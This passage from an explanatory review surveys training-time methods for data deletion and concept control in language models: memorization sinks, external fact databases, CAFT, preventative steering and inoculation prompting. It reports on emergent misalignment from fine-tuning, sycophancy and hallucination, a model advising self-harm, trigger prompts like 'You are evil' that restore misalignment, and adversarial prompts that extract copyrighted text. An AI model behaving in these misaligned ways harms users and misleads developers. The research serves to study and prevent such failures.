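A source can be a single document, everything from one publisher, or a group of documents on one topic. The developer uses the source's name to seed a random number generator, which selects the source's sinks. The same name always gives the same selection, so the developer doesn't need to store a list. Unlike in the earlier method, the sinks stay in use after training. When someone enters a prompt, the system compares it with a summary vector for each source and switches on the sinks of the closest one. To remove a source, the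 developer ensures that its selection is never used.

The main test treated each of Wikipedia's roughly 6 million articles as a source. Ghosal and colleagues pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters for seven passes over Wikipedia, about 32 billion tokens in all. Each MLP had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sinks, 100 of which were on for each article. Two articles therefore had an average of 100 × 100 / 8,000 = 1.25 sinks in common per layer.

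Although this overlap is small, articles still share sinks, and each sink is on for one article in 80, or about 75,000 articles. Each article has its own combination of sinks, and there are far more possible combinations than articles. This lets the method handle millions of sources without millions of separate modules.

It also makes permanent deletion harder. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer could permanently zero the sinks of an unwanted source. Deleting one article this way would also remove about one of the 100 sinks used by every other article. Because the selections are random, deleting about 55 articles would zero half the pool. The experiments used a reversible form of deletion, which leaves the weights unchanged and runs the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. Anyone with the weights, the random number generator and the article's title could switch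 the original sinks back on. This may be acceptable for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but it wouldn't protect a model with published weights.

### Does deleting an article match retraining without it?

Ghosal and colleagues took factual sentences from the articles and had GPT-5 turn them into fill-in-the-blank questions with plausible wrong answers. They scored each fact by its truth ratio, which compares the probability of the right answer with the average for the wrong ones:

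$$\text{truth ratio} = \frac{P(\hat a)^{1/|\hat a|}}{\frac{1}{|A|} \sum_{a \in A} P(a)^{1/|a|}},$$

where $\hat a$ is the right answer in different words, $A$ is the set of wrong answers, and $|a|$ is the length of an answer. The exponents stop long answers from scoring worse merely because they are long. A ratio above 1 counts as knowing the fact.

The best possible result of deletion is a model that behaves as if it had never seen the article, so they also retrained a model without the target articles. They then sorted the facts into three groups:

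| Type of fact | Where it appears | Retrained model | NULLs with the article's sinks off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | Several articles | Knows it | Knows it |
| Inferred | Only the target article | Gets it right anyway | Gets it right anyway |
| Unique | Only the target article | Doesn't know it | Doesn't know it |

The inferred facts are those a model can work out from other articles, so by this standard a deletion method that removed them would remove too much. Two post-hoc unlearning methods removed too much in a broader sense, because they lowered the truth ratio on facts from related articles at a similar rate to facts from the target article.

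Separating the sources did not make the model noticeably worse. It recalled about as many facts from individual articles as a standard transformer of the same size and averaged 56.0% on four general benchmarks, compared with 55.5% for the transformer.

The number of active sinks limited how much the model could learn about each article. In tests on a quarter of Wikipedia, the average truth ratio on facts found in only one article rose from about 1 with 50 active sinks per article to about 5.8 with 250. Adding active sinks had no consistent effect on how well deletion worked. With a smaller pool of sinks, the articles' selections overlapped more, and slightly more of this knowledge ended up in the shared neurons.

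### The Harry Potter books

In a second experiment with much larger sources, Ghosal and colleagues grouped web pages into 5,000 clusters by topic and added the seven Harry Potter books as one more source. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on all 3.8 billion tokens, and trained another model on the web pages alone.

With the books' sinks switched off, the model matched the one trained without the books, both in its loss on the text and in its truth ratio on 200 questions. When given the first words of the series, about Mr. and Mrs. Dursley, the model mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime with the sinks on, but wrote about a city council and an association of colleges with them off.

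They then searched for adversarial prompts, strings of tokens chosen to make the model reproduce passages from the books. Finding such prompts was about as hard with the sinks off as it was for a model trained without the books. In a relearning test, they fine-tuned the models on part of the books and measured the loss on the rest. The NULLs model learned at about the same rate as the model trained without the books, whereas a standard transformer treated with NPO, a post-hoc unlearning method, recovered within 10 steps.

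These strong results suggest that the shared neurons kept little that was specific to the books. But the sinks were only switched off, and the weights that held the knowledge were still in the model. The tests therefore don't measure what an attacker could recover by switching the sinks back on.

The system picks only one source for each prompt, so a question that depends on details from two articles gets the sinks of just one. There is also no established way to handle a request to delete parts of several sources chosen before training, such as everything about one person. Ghosal and colleagues leave open whether the separation would survive fine-tuning the model to follow instructions.

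### Deleting a source is different from deleting a capability

Deleting a source from a NULL is meant to give the same result as retraining without it, so the model keeps facts that appear in many sources by design. That is the right result for copyright or privacy. If a newspaper withdraws an investigation into a polluting company, the model should lose what only that article reported and keep what it learned about environmental law from other sources.

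Retaining the knowledge that sources share would be a failure if the goal were to remove dangerous knowledge. Suppose a developer trains on 10,000 virology papers and treats each one as a source. Laboratory methods that recur across the papers would be stored in the shared neurons, so switching off the sinks of all 10,000 papers would remove the details specific to each paper but leave the common methods in place.

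The developer could instead treat all virology as one source, as in the Harry Potter experiment. But virology overlaps with medicine and cell biology far more than Harry Potter overlaps with most web pages, so training on other documents would keep reinforcing much of the virology knowledge in the shared neurons. By contrast, Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM limits how often sensitive text can update the general weights.

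In the closest experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology with a version of SGTM that they say closely resembles memorisation sinks. It masked only the first layer of each MLP and let biology articles update the attention modules and the MLPs' outgoing weights. At the same loss on other subjects, this version and another that left only the outgoing weights unmasked both left the model with more knowledge of biology than full SGTM or either data filter did. The comparison with sinks is imperfect because all the biology articles used one fixed group of neurons and some gradient masks remained, but it suggests that sinks are poorly suited to removing a whole subject.

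When deleting a source is enough, sinks have the practical advantage of not needing a classifier to judge whether a document's content is dangerous. The developer only needs to know where each document came from, which is usually on record.

### Storing facts outside the network

A limited-memory language model takes this separation further by looking facts up in an external database. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, used a smaller language model to mark facts in Wikipedia and turn each into a database entry, such as "Napoleon, birth date: August 15, 1769". In the training text, a database query comes just before the date. The loss includes the query but not the value the database returns, so the model learns to look up Napoleon's birth date and gets no direct training on the answer. A developer can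 then delete a fact by deleting its database entry.

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion on biographies of 200 invented authors, using an existing 1-billion-parameter model that they fine-tuned to use the database. After they deleted the entries for 5% of the material, a statistical test could not distinguish the model from one that had never seen that material, and the model's other abilities were unaffected. Invented authors are an easy case, though, because nothing else in the training data mentions them.

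Real facts are harder to keep out of the weights. Zhao and colleagues also pretrained a 382-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tested how often it completed factual statements correctly. It scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it, while an ordinary model of the same size scored 52.0%. The limited-memory model's weights still held considerable factual knowledge, though less than the ordinary model's. Some answers may be easy to guess, and the annotation misses some mentions of facts.

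In *Co-LMLM*, Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) replaced these rigid entries with short passages of text that the model finds through a vector search. This let them pretrain on general web text as well as Wikipedia. Their 360-million-parameter model could draw on about 2.2 billion entries, and it did about as well as GPT-4o mini, a commercial OpenAI model, on a test of short factual questions. Each entry is linked to its source document, so a developer could delete a document by deleting its entries, although a fact from it might remain in another document's entries. Feldman and colleagues point out that *Memorization Sinks* still keeps the knowledge inside the model.

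*Models Designed to Forget* (2026) applies a similar idea to image and medical datasets, with an external memory from which a developer can delete individual training examples. But a database can only store knowledge that a model can look up, so a skill such as troubleshooting a failed experiment would still have to be in the weights. Zhao and colleagues limited their database to simple facts about people, places and things, and acknowledge that it is unclear how to extend the approach to more abstract knowledge.

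## Why can both removing and adding a concept during fine-tuning stop a model from learning it?

The methods so far control where a model stores unwanted material. Two others, both from July 2025, control which concepts it picks up from flawed data. Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) deletes an unwanted concept from the model's activations during fine-tuning, while preventative steering adds the concept to them. Both interventions end when training does, and the model then usually shows less of the unwanted trait than it would after ordinary fine-tuning.

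The usual test case is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that suggested self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question after being fine-tuned on code with hidden security flaws.

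### Finding a concept direction

Both methods need a concept direction, and the simplest way to get one is to take a difference of means. In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) had a model answer the same questions twice, once instructed to be evil and once as a helpful assistant. A second model scored every answer for evil from 0 to 100, and they kept a pair only if the evil answer scored at least 50 and the helpful one scored below 50. They then averaged the activations over each set of answers and subtracted the helpful average from the evil one to get one vector per layer. Researchers call this kind of vector a persona vector when the concept is a character trait.

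This only works for a concept that somebody has thought to look for, but principal component analysis (PCA) can find unexpected ones. The developer fine-tunes the model in the ordinary way, then runs the same text through the original and fine-tuned models and subtracts one set of activations from the other. PCA finds the direction along which these differences vary most, then the direction of next-greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The directions are unlabeled, so somebody has to read the texts that lie furthest along each one and work out what they have in common.

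The third tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i,$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions and most of the weights $f_i$ are zero for any given input. Ideally each direction stands for one concept, but the quality is uneven. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, started with a dictionary of 65,536 directions and kept only 16,261. They dropped the rest because they were active too rarely or too often, or because their meaning was unclear.

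### Deleting the concept

Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, introduced CAFT. If $v$ is a concept direction of length 1 and $h$ is an activation vector, CAFT replaces $h$ with

$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v.$$

The number $h \cdot v$ measures how far $h$ lies along $v$, and the formula subtracts that much of $v$ from $h$. For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $h = (2, 1)$, then $h \cdot v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2$, so CAFT subtracts $2v = (1.2, 1.6)$ and leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. The result is perpendicular to $v$, since $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.8 \times 0.6 = 0$.

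If instead $h = (-1, -3)$, then $h \cdot v = -3$. CAFT subtracts $-3v$, which again gives $(0.8, -0.6)$. The two activations differed only in how much of the concept they contained, so later layers now receive the same vector in both cases.

The backward pass applies the same projection to the gradient. If the gradient with respect to $h'$ is $g$, earlier layers receive $g - (g \cdot v)\,v$, which has no component along $v$, so they get no signal through this point to strengthen or weaken the concept. To delete several concepts, CAFT removes the whole subspace that their directions span.

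For the main test, Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on insecure code. They searched for directions using only the training data and the fine-tuned models' replies to generic prompts, without looking at the questions used to test for misalignment. Some of the directions they found were active on text about illegal activities, violence or secrets. They then fine-tuned the original models again with the chosen directions deleted.

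With the PCA directions, misaligned answers became 18 times rarer in Qwen and 6 times rarer in Mistral, and both models could still write insecure code. SAE directions also helped, but less.

A model that learns less from its training data might also become less misaligned, so Casademunt and colleagues compared CAFT with training on fewer examples of insecure code. Among models that wrote equally insecure code, those trained with CAFT were much less misaligned. Deleting directions that researchers had picked out by reading examples worked better than deleting random directions or the highest-ranked ones.

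Two multiple-choice tasks resembled the Waterbirds problem, with a misleading cue that agreed with the right answer in all the training data. In the first, the model had to complete a sentence with the grammatically correct pronoun, but a link between gender and profession gave the same answer. In the second, each prompt combined two questions on different topics, such as sport and sentiment, and the model had to learn to ignore one of them. Casademunt and colleagues tested the models on data in which the cue pointed to the wrong answer. Ordinary fine-tuning failed on the pronoun task and on most pairs of topics. CAFT raised accuracy from nearly 0% to nearly 100% in some cases, and SAE directions worked better than PCA on these tasks.

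CAFT failed on one pair of topics, subject-verb agreement and pronouns. Casademunt and colleagues had trouble finding directions that separated the two. They consider CAFT's dependence on interpretability tools a major limitation, along with the manual work of reading examples. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) objects that CAFT requires someone to train and interpret an SAE for every model. This objection applies only to the SAE version of the method. The PCA version needs no SAE and did best against emergent misalignment, but someone still has to interpret its directions.

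More fundamentally, CAFT rules out some ways of fitting the data but doesn't select the right one from the rest. If the chosen directions capture only part of a concept, the model may still use the remainder. Even if the concept is deleted completely, the model could learn some other unwanted solution.

### Adding the concept

Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which replaces $h$ with

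$$\tilde h = h + \varepsilon v$$

during fine-tuning, where $v$ is the persona vector of the unwanted trait and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength. After training, the developer stops adding the vector. The idea is that the vector already supplies the trait, so the model's weights don't have to change to produce it.

A network with two weights shows how deleting a concept and adding it can both stop a model from learning it. Let $a$ be how strongly the model activates the evil direction, and let $b$ be the strength of a narrow habit, such as leaving security holes in code. Both start at zero, the prediction on the training data is $a + b$, and the target is 1. As in the earlier examples, any weight that can change moves by half the current error at each step.

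| Intervention during training | Prediction before training | Final $a$ | Final $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delete the concept | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Add 0.5 of the concept | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Add 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Deleting the concept leaves an error that only the narrow habit can correct, so the model learns the habit alone. Adding the right amount of the concept leaves no error, so neither weight changes. Adding too much reverses the sign of the error, so training pushes the trait below its starting level.

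In this example, steering also stops the model from learning the narrow habit, because the two weights are interchangeable. In a real model, they are only partly interchangeable. For example, an evil direction might make a model willing to write insecure code, but it doesn't contain the details of a particular security hole.

Kaczér and colleagues measured both kinds of learning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned it on subtly harmful answers in four fields, then counted misaligned answers to general questions and to new questions from the same field. Each result comes from a single run.

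| Training data | General questions, no steering | General questions, steering | Same field, no steering | Same field, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 0.1% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Legal | 25.3% | 1.0% | 22.7% | 3.9% |
| Medical | 19.8% | 0.2% | 51.7% | 29.7% |
| Security | 26.3% | 1.8% | 16.8% | 6.2% |

Steering reduced general misalignment by an average of 96.6%. The model learned the narrow task in code as well as it did without steering, but it learned much less of the task in the other three fields. Giving harmful legal advice may require little more than willingness, which the vector supplies, while writing insecure code also requires specific knowledge. Developers are unlikely to want a model that gives harmful legal advice, but the result shows that steering can block more of the training data's content than they intended.

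### Learning facts without learning to invent them

In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi tested the method on data that a developer would want a model to learn. They wrote 1,000 facts about events that happened after Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training data ended, and turned each into 20 short conversations. New facts are hard for the model to distinguish from made-up ones, so fine-tuning on new facts could also teach it to state facts it hasn't learned.

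Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the new facts from about 6% to 93%, but made the model hallucinate more. Chen and Arditi then tried preventative steering, which adds the hallucination vector in every layer during fine-tuning. At the strength that returned hallucination to its original level, accuracy on the new facts was 79%. They also tried inference-time steering, which fine-tunes the model normally and subtracts the vector whenever the finished model runs. Reducing hallucination to the same level this way left accuracy at only 37% and lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam. Preventative steering did not lower MMLU scores.

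A developer won't always know whether a dataset would teach a bad trait, so it matters whether steering does harm when the dataset wouldn't. Chen and Arditi used steering while fine-tuning on correct medical answers and saw almost no change in MMLU scores. Kaczér and colleagues taught the 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions in Faroese, and it scored 48.8% with the evil vector and 41.6% without it.

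The method worked much worse with reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, and without a vector its accuracy rose from 66.3% to 90.7%. With a weak evil vector in place during training, accuracy ended at 66.0%, and with a vector five times as strong it fell to 38.3%. One possible reason is that in reinforcement learning a model learns from its own answers, so the vector changes the training data as well as how the model learns from it.

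### A side effect that MMLU missed

In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) checked whether steering against one trait also changes how often a model refuses harmful requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that teaches hallucination or sycophancy (flattering agreement with the user), while steering at a range of strengths.

Steering with the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination, the trait it targeted. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with 72.3% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. At the highest steering strength, it complied with only 4.4% but still scored 77.3 out of 100 for hallucination. Fine-tuning on the hallucination data had made the models less likely to refuse, and Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this.

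Steering against sycophancy had smaller and less consistent effects, some of them harmful. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compliance on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%. In a larger Qwen model, HarmBench compliance ended where it had started, but compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. MMLU scores moved by at most 2.1 points as the steering strength varied, so a developer who checked only general ability would have seen nothing wrong. Each result comes from one run, so the smaller changes are uncertain.

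### When deleting a concept adds it

Deletion and addition are different operations in the two-weight example, but in a real model deleting a concept can amount to adding it. When Casademunt and colleagues announced CAFT, a reader pointed out, as Chen and colleagues had before, that zero has no special meaning in the residual stream. A model's activations on ordinary text may average well below zero along the evil direction, in which case setting that component to zero moves them towards evil. The activation $(-1, -3)$ from the earlier example lay at −3 along $v$, so deleting the concept added $3v$ to it. CAFT might therefore work only because it sometimes acts as preventative steering.

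Casademunt and colleagues replied with an experiment that separated CAFT's two effects. One version deleted the concept in the forward pass but let gradients through as usual. The other left the forward pass unchanged and deleted the gradient along the concept directions. The second version resembles gradient routing, except that it masks directions instead of neurons and uses the same mask for all the data. They tried both versions on the two models from the insecure-code test, here called A and B because they did not say in the reply which was which.

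| What the method deletes | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Activations and gradients (full CAFT) | Less misalignment | Less misalignment |
| Activations only | Nearly as good as full CAFT | No improvement |
| Gradients only | Did not work | Most of the effect of full CAFT |

Most of the benefit came from the change to the activations in model A and from the change to the gradients in model B.

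Casademunt then checked which way the deletion moved the activations. On average, deleting a concept amounts to subtracting its mean projection, the average of $(h \cdot v)\,v$ over the training data. She trained each model with a constant vector in place of the deletion. In model A, subtracting the mean projection reduced misalignment, so the deletion had probably been steering towards misalignment. In model B, adding the mean projection reduced misalignment, so the deletion had probably been steering away from it, which by itself gives no protection. In both models, she had to multiply the vector by about three to five to get close to CAFT's full effect.

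Much of the explanation is that CAFT can protect a model either by supplying the trait, just as preventative steering does, or by blocking the updates that would teach it. The evidence comes from only two models and one task, and Casademunt couldn't say why blocking the gradients was enough in only one of the models. She suggested that model A may have had other ways to become misaligned, such as making later layers respond more strongly to the same direction or using a different direction.

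The distinction affects the choice of method. Casademunt suggests deletion for misleading cues such as the link between gender and profession, where the model should ignore the concept in either direction. She thinks steering may suit emergent misalignment better, because knowing that the code is malicious may be too useful for predicting it. Steering also works with more vectors, because a steering vector only has to produce similar behaviour, while blocking gradients protects only against the directions that fine-tuning would have changed.

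### Which way does training push?

Grant and colleagues studied how preventative steering affects the gradient. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 4,681 conversations in which the assistant is openly malicious. For example, when a user asks how to help someone become more open to other perspectives, the assistant recommends gaslighting and isolation. They added the evil vector after layer 20 of the model's 28.

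Grant and colleagues compared adding the unwanted trait through activations with inoculation prompting, which adds it through words. During fine-tuning, each conversation includes an instruction such as "You are an evil, malicious assistant", which the developer leaves out afterwards. They chose the instruction for each example at random from three versions.

To compare the methods fairly, they set the strength of each by its effect on a harmless trait, writing in capital letters. They rewrote all the malicious answers in capitals and measured how much of the capitalisation the model learned along with the malice. The first two rows of the table describe the models after training, with capitalisation measured in separate runs on the rewritten data. The last two rows describe the model before fine-tuning, as it processed the malicious data with the vector or the instruction in place.

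| | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evil" score (0–100) | 91.7 | 33.3 | 31.6 |
| Share of letters in capitals | 99.4% | 50.8% | 54.8% |
| Training signal along the evil direction | 0.0122 | −0.0214 | 0.0023 |
| Loss on the malicious answers | 3.703 | 3.968 | 3.358 |

Both methods cut the evil score by about two thirds, but they also cut the harmless capitalisation roughly in half. Stronger settings reduced capitalisation further. With a single fixed instruction, the evil score on the rewritten data fell to 1.8, but only 2.4% of letters were capitals. With steering at strength 3 instead of 2, the evil score was 18.4 and the share of capitals was 11.5%. At these settings, the methods seem to limit what the model learns from the data in general more than they target the bad trait.

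How much harmless learning survives depends on the training settings, though. With a single evil instruction, the model learned 2% as many capitals as without one under Grant and colleagues' own settings, and 39% as many under another team's settings for inoculation prompting.

The third row is the cosine between the persona vector and the direction in which gradient descent would move the activations. It is positive when training pushes the activations towards the trait and negative when training pushes them away. The cosines are small because the activations have thousands of dimensions and the gradient has components in most of them. Without a defence, the data pushed the model towards evil. Steering reversed this push, while inoculation prompts reduced it almost to zero.

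The two-weight example has the same reversal when the developer adds more of the concept than the data calls for. There is a general reason for it. The developer adds $\varepsilon v$ at every token position $t$, so by the chain rule the loss changes with the strength at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon} = \sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \cdot v.$$

The right-hand side is the total gradient along $v$. Training also pushes the activations towards the trait as long as adding more of the vector lowers the loss, and away from it once adding more raises the loss. Grant and colleagues found the lowest loss at a strength of 0.75, close to where the cosine changed sign. Their main setting of 2 is well beyond that point, which is why steering raised the loss in the table.

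The usual explanation, that the vector saves the model from having to learn the trait, doesn't fully account for this. It implies that protection would be best at a strength of about 0.75, where the vector helps most with prediction, but the evil score was still 63.3 at a strength of 1, and it fell to 33.3 at 2 and 2.8 at 9. At these higher strengths, training was correcting for too much evil. After training at a strength of 2, the model's activations without the vector were also less far along the evil direction than the original model's.

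Inoculation prompts fit the usual explanation better, because they made the malicious answers easier to predict. The explanation may still be partly right for steering, because the loss in the table is an average over all the words in an answer and could rise even if the vector made the malicious words easier to predict. Grant and colleagues leave this for future work.

### Does the reversed signal cause the protection?

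To test whether the direction of the push matters, Grant and colleagues changed the gradient directly and left the activations alone. For one pass through the malicious data, they forced the component of the gradient along the evil direction to point away from the trait in every layer. The model's evil score was 0.5, compared with 90.0 after normal training. When they forced the component to point towards the trait, a model trained on harmless data scored 97.7. Forcing the gradient along a random direction made no difference. These interventions are too crude to use in practice. Forcing the gradient towards the trait made the model write less coherently, and longer training with either version made it produce gibberish.

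Removing the component altogether, which is close to the gradient-only version of CAFT, gave an evil score of 89.6, almost the same as without the change. This matches model A, where deleting the gradient alone did not work. It also shows that a model can acquire a trait without any direct push along its persona vector, presumably through other directions or changes in later layers.

Removing the same component during preventative steering raised the evil score from 23.6 to 43.2, which is still less than half the undefended score. The reversed push therefore explains some of steering's protection, but not most of it. Removing the component made no difference for inoculation prompting.

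Another possibility is that the model learns to be evil only when the vector is present, in which case any unusual vector should have the same effect. Grant and colleagues tried a random vector of the same length, and the model kept 98% of its evil score. A sycophancy vector was almost as ineffective. But when they tested the steered model with a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) from the one used in training, its evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, so much of the evil it had learned was apparently tied to the original prompt.

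With steering, the gradient pushed away from the trait for all six traits and all four models in their main comparison, although for sycophancy it already did so slightly without steering. The size of the shift in the gradient did not predict how well steering worked. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering against hallucination shifted the gradient strongly but lowered the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0. Tang and colleagues also found that steering protected only weakly against hallucination. Both teams steered a single layer and used training data full of hallucinations. Chen and Arditi brought hallucination back to its original level, but they steered every layer and trained on true facts, so it's hard to say which difference mattered.

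### How inoculation prompting differs

Steering and inoculation prompts differ most clearly in how they affect traits a model already has. Grant and colleagues took a model with an evil score of 91.7 and fine-tuned it further on the same malicious data. Compared with undefended training, steering lowered the final score by 61.0 points, while the three inoculation prompts lowered it by only 0.7. A single fixed prompt did lower a milder existing trait, but much less than steering. This is roughly what we would expect if steering pushes the trait down and prompts only stop the data from pushing it up.

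The distinction isn't absolute. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a mixture of playfulness and brevity, using prompts that asked for brief answers. The model became almost as playful as it would have without these prompts, but hardly any briefer. In one case, a prompt that brought out more of a trait than the training favoured led to less of it afterwards, much like steering beyond the point of lowest loss.

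Inoculation prompting is much easier to use than steering because it needs no access to the model's activations. It also did not harm the mathematics training that steering ruined. In Kaczér and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, however, it reduced emergent misalignment far less than steering did. A prompt can also still bring out the trait. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that a model inoculated during training on insecure code behaved well by default but became misaligned again when told "You are evil". *Conditional misalignment* (2026) likewise warns that common remedies can leave bad behaviour that appears only in certain contexts.

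### Could these methods work in pretraining?

All the results for CAFT and preventative steering come from fine-tuning, and nobody seems to have tried either method in pretraining. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) argue for doing so in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*. They extracted persona vectors from saved versions of OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and found usable ones after only 0.22% of pretraining. These early vectors could still steer the finished chat model.

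But the directions also changed during pretraining. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, so a developer who deleted or added a fixed direction from the start would soon be using an outdated one. Different traits formed at different times. Evil was nearly as steerable after about 12 billion tokens as it ever became, whereas humour was barely steerable by the end of pretraining. She, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, found that even closely related concepts such as anger and sadness become steerable at different stages.

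Before the model has a direction for the concept, there is nothing to remove, and adding a vector that later layers can't yet use would probably act like noise. Intervening briefly once the direction appears may not be enough either. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 linguistic concepts through the pretraining of two models. For some concepts, the loss was sensitive to the concept's directions repeatedly or over long periods. A developer would probably have to keep finding the direction and intervening on it.

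*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) moves part of inoculation to the stage between pretraining and post-training, but it uses prompts. The most similar work in pretraining is MANCELLE, a pair of models with 400 million and 3 billion parameters that Castillo and colleagues trained from scratch. While a MANCELLE model learns to predict a passage, a separate input indicates some of the concepts that the passage does and doesn't contain. The larger model uses 844 concepts, each a group of related SAE directions.

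Like preventative steering, Castillo and colleagues' method supplies a concept from outside, so the model has less need to infer it from the text. But its purpose is almost the opposite, because they want the model to rely on the extra input so that developers can control its output after training. The input therefore stays in use, and the model still learns to write text that expresses each concept, including any that a developer might have wanted to keep out.

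## Does a suppressed concept come back in another form?

Grant and colleagues' model became evil even when they removed the part of the gradient that lay along the evil direction. A related problem is re-encoding, in which a suppressed concept reappears in another direction or form. Re-encoding could undermine any method that targets a chosen direction. It could also make models harder to inspect, because the probes (small classifiers) that developers use to read concepts from a model's activations may stop working once the encoding changes.

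Goodfire acknowledged the problem in its essay about the pirate who does mathematics, writing that projecting the pirate directions out of the gradient fails because the model learns a way around the projection. Fel and colleagues, who work at the company, later studied where suppressed concepts move. They fine-tuned vision and language models with up to 32 billion parameters, and used toy networks to work out why the concepts move.

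### Expressing a concept and relying on it

A model can represent a concept without acting on it. For example, a model that screens job applications may register an applicant's gender, but its score shouldn't depend on gender. Fel and colleagues call such dependence "reliance" and distinguish it from "expression", which is how much of a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations. A chatbot has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it, so its developer wants it to rely on the concept of harm without expressing harm in its answers.

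To enforce a rule of either kind, they add a penalty to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{R}(\theta) + \lambda\,\omega(\theta),$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary loss, $\omega$ measures how badly the model breaks the rule, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

For expression, $\omega$ adds up a probe's scores over the text the model generates. In reinforcement learning, this total is subtracted from the reward.

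For reliance, they split the model at one layer. The lower part produces an activation $z$, and the upper part turns it into a score $s(z)$, such as the score for "waterbird". If $v$ is the concept direction, the simplest penalty is

$$\omega = \mathbb{E}\big[(\nabla s(z) \cdot v)^2\big].$$

The term $\nabla s(z) \cdot v$ is the rate at which the score changes as the activation moves along $v$. A variant called Gradient × Input multiplies this rate by $z \cdot v$, which is how far the activation already extends along $v$. For example, if the waterbird score rises by 0.2 for each unit of "water background" and an image contains 3 units of it, the product is 0.6 and the penalty is its square, 0.36. Another variant, Shuffle, replaces an image's background component with another image's and penalises any change in the score.

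The penalty only works if $v$ is the direction along which activations change with the concept. With the vision model's weights frozen, using a difference of means for $v$ gave about 90% accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background, while using a trained probe's direction gave about 80%. A probe is trained to find the direction that best detects the concept, which isn't necessarily the direction along which the activations change with it.

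### Moving to another direction

In another test with their Waterbirds classifier, Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction once, before training, and kept penalising it. Accuracy rose, but the direction separating water from land in the activations moved steadily away from the original one. It hardly moved without the penalty. The classifier had stopped responding to the original direction, but its lower layers were encoding the background along a new one, where the penalty had no effect.

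A small linear network shows why this happens. Its lower part, with weights $W$, turns the input into an activation. A fixed projection $P$ then deletes the direction that holds an unwanted feature $x_u$, and the upper part, with weights $w$, makes a prediction from what is left. The weights that carry the unwanted feature into the activation change at the rate

$$\dot{W}_u = -(P w)\,\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x_u],$$

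where $\delta$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction. The expectation measures how closely the remaining error follows the unwanted feature. If the feature would still help with prediction, the expectation isn't zero and the network starts rebuilding it immediately. The new encoding grows along $Pw$, the direction that the upper part already reads.

Suppose that an activation has two entries, one holding the unwanted feature $x$ and the other a legitimate feature $c$. The features are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the right answer is $c + x/2$. The projection deletes the first entry, and the upper part of the network multiplies the second by a fixed weight of 1, so the network predicts $c$ and misses $x/2$. The weight $u$ that carries $x$ into the second entry starts at 0, and training moves it towards 0.5. If each step covers half the remaining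 distance, $u$ goes to 0.25, then 0.375, and so on. The second entry approaches $c + x/2$, so the network learns to use $x$ to produce the right answer even with the projection in place. Deleting the second entry would remove $x$, but it would also remove $c$.

The rate also depends on what else the network can learn. If other features already explain the right answer, no error remains to push the network to rebuild the unwanted feature. In Waterbirds, the bird alone is enough to get every training label right. In the example with $x$ and $c$, however, the right answer depends on $x$, so training will keep bringing it back.

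One remedy is to re-estimate the concept's direction during training. Fel and colleagues did this every 100 steps in their main Waterbirds experiments. Each update removes the rebuilt encoding but also raises the loss again, which causes the network to start rebuilding it. Updates therefore have to come faster than the concept's direction changes. Updating every 50 steps was fast enough, and worst-case accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%.

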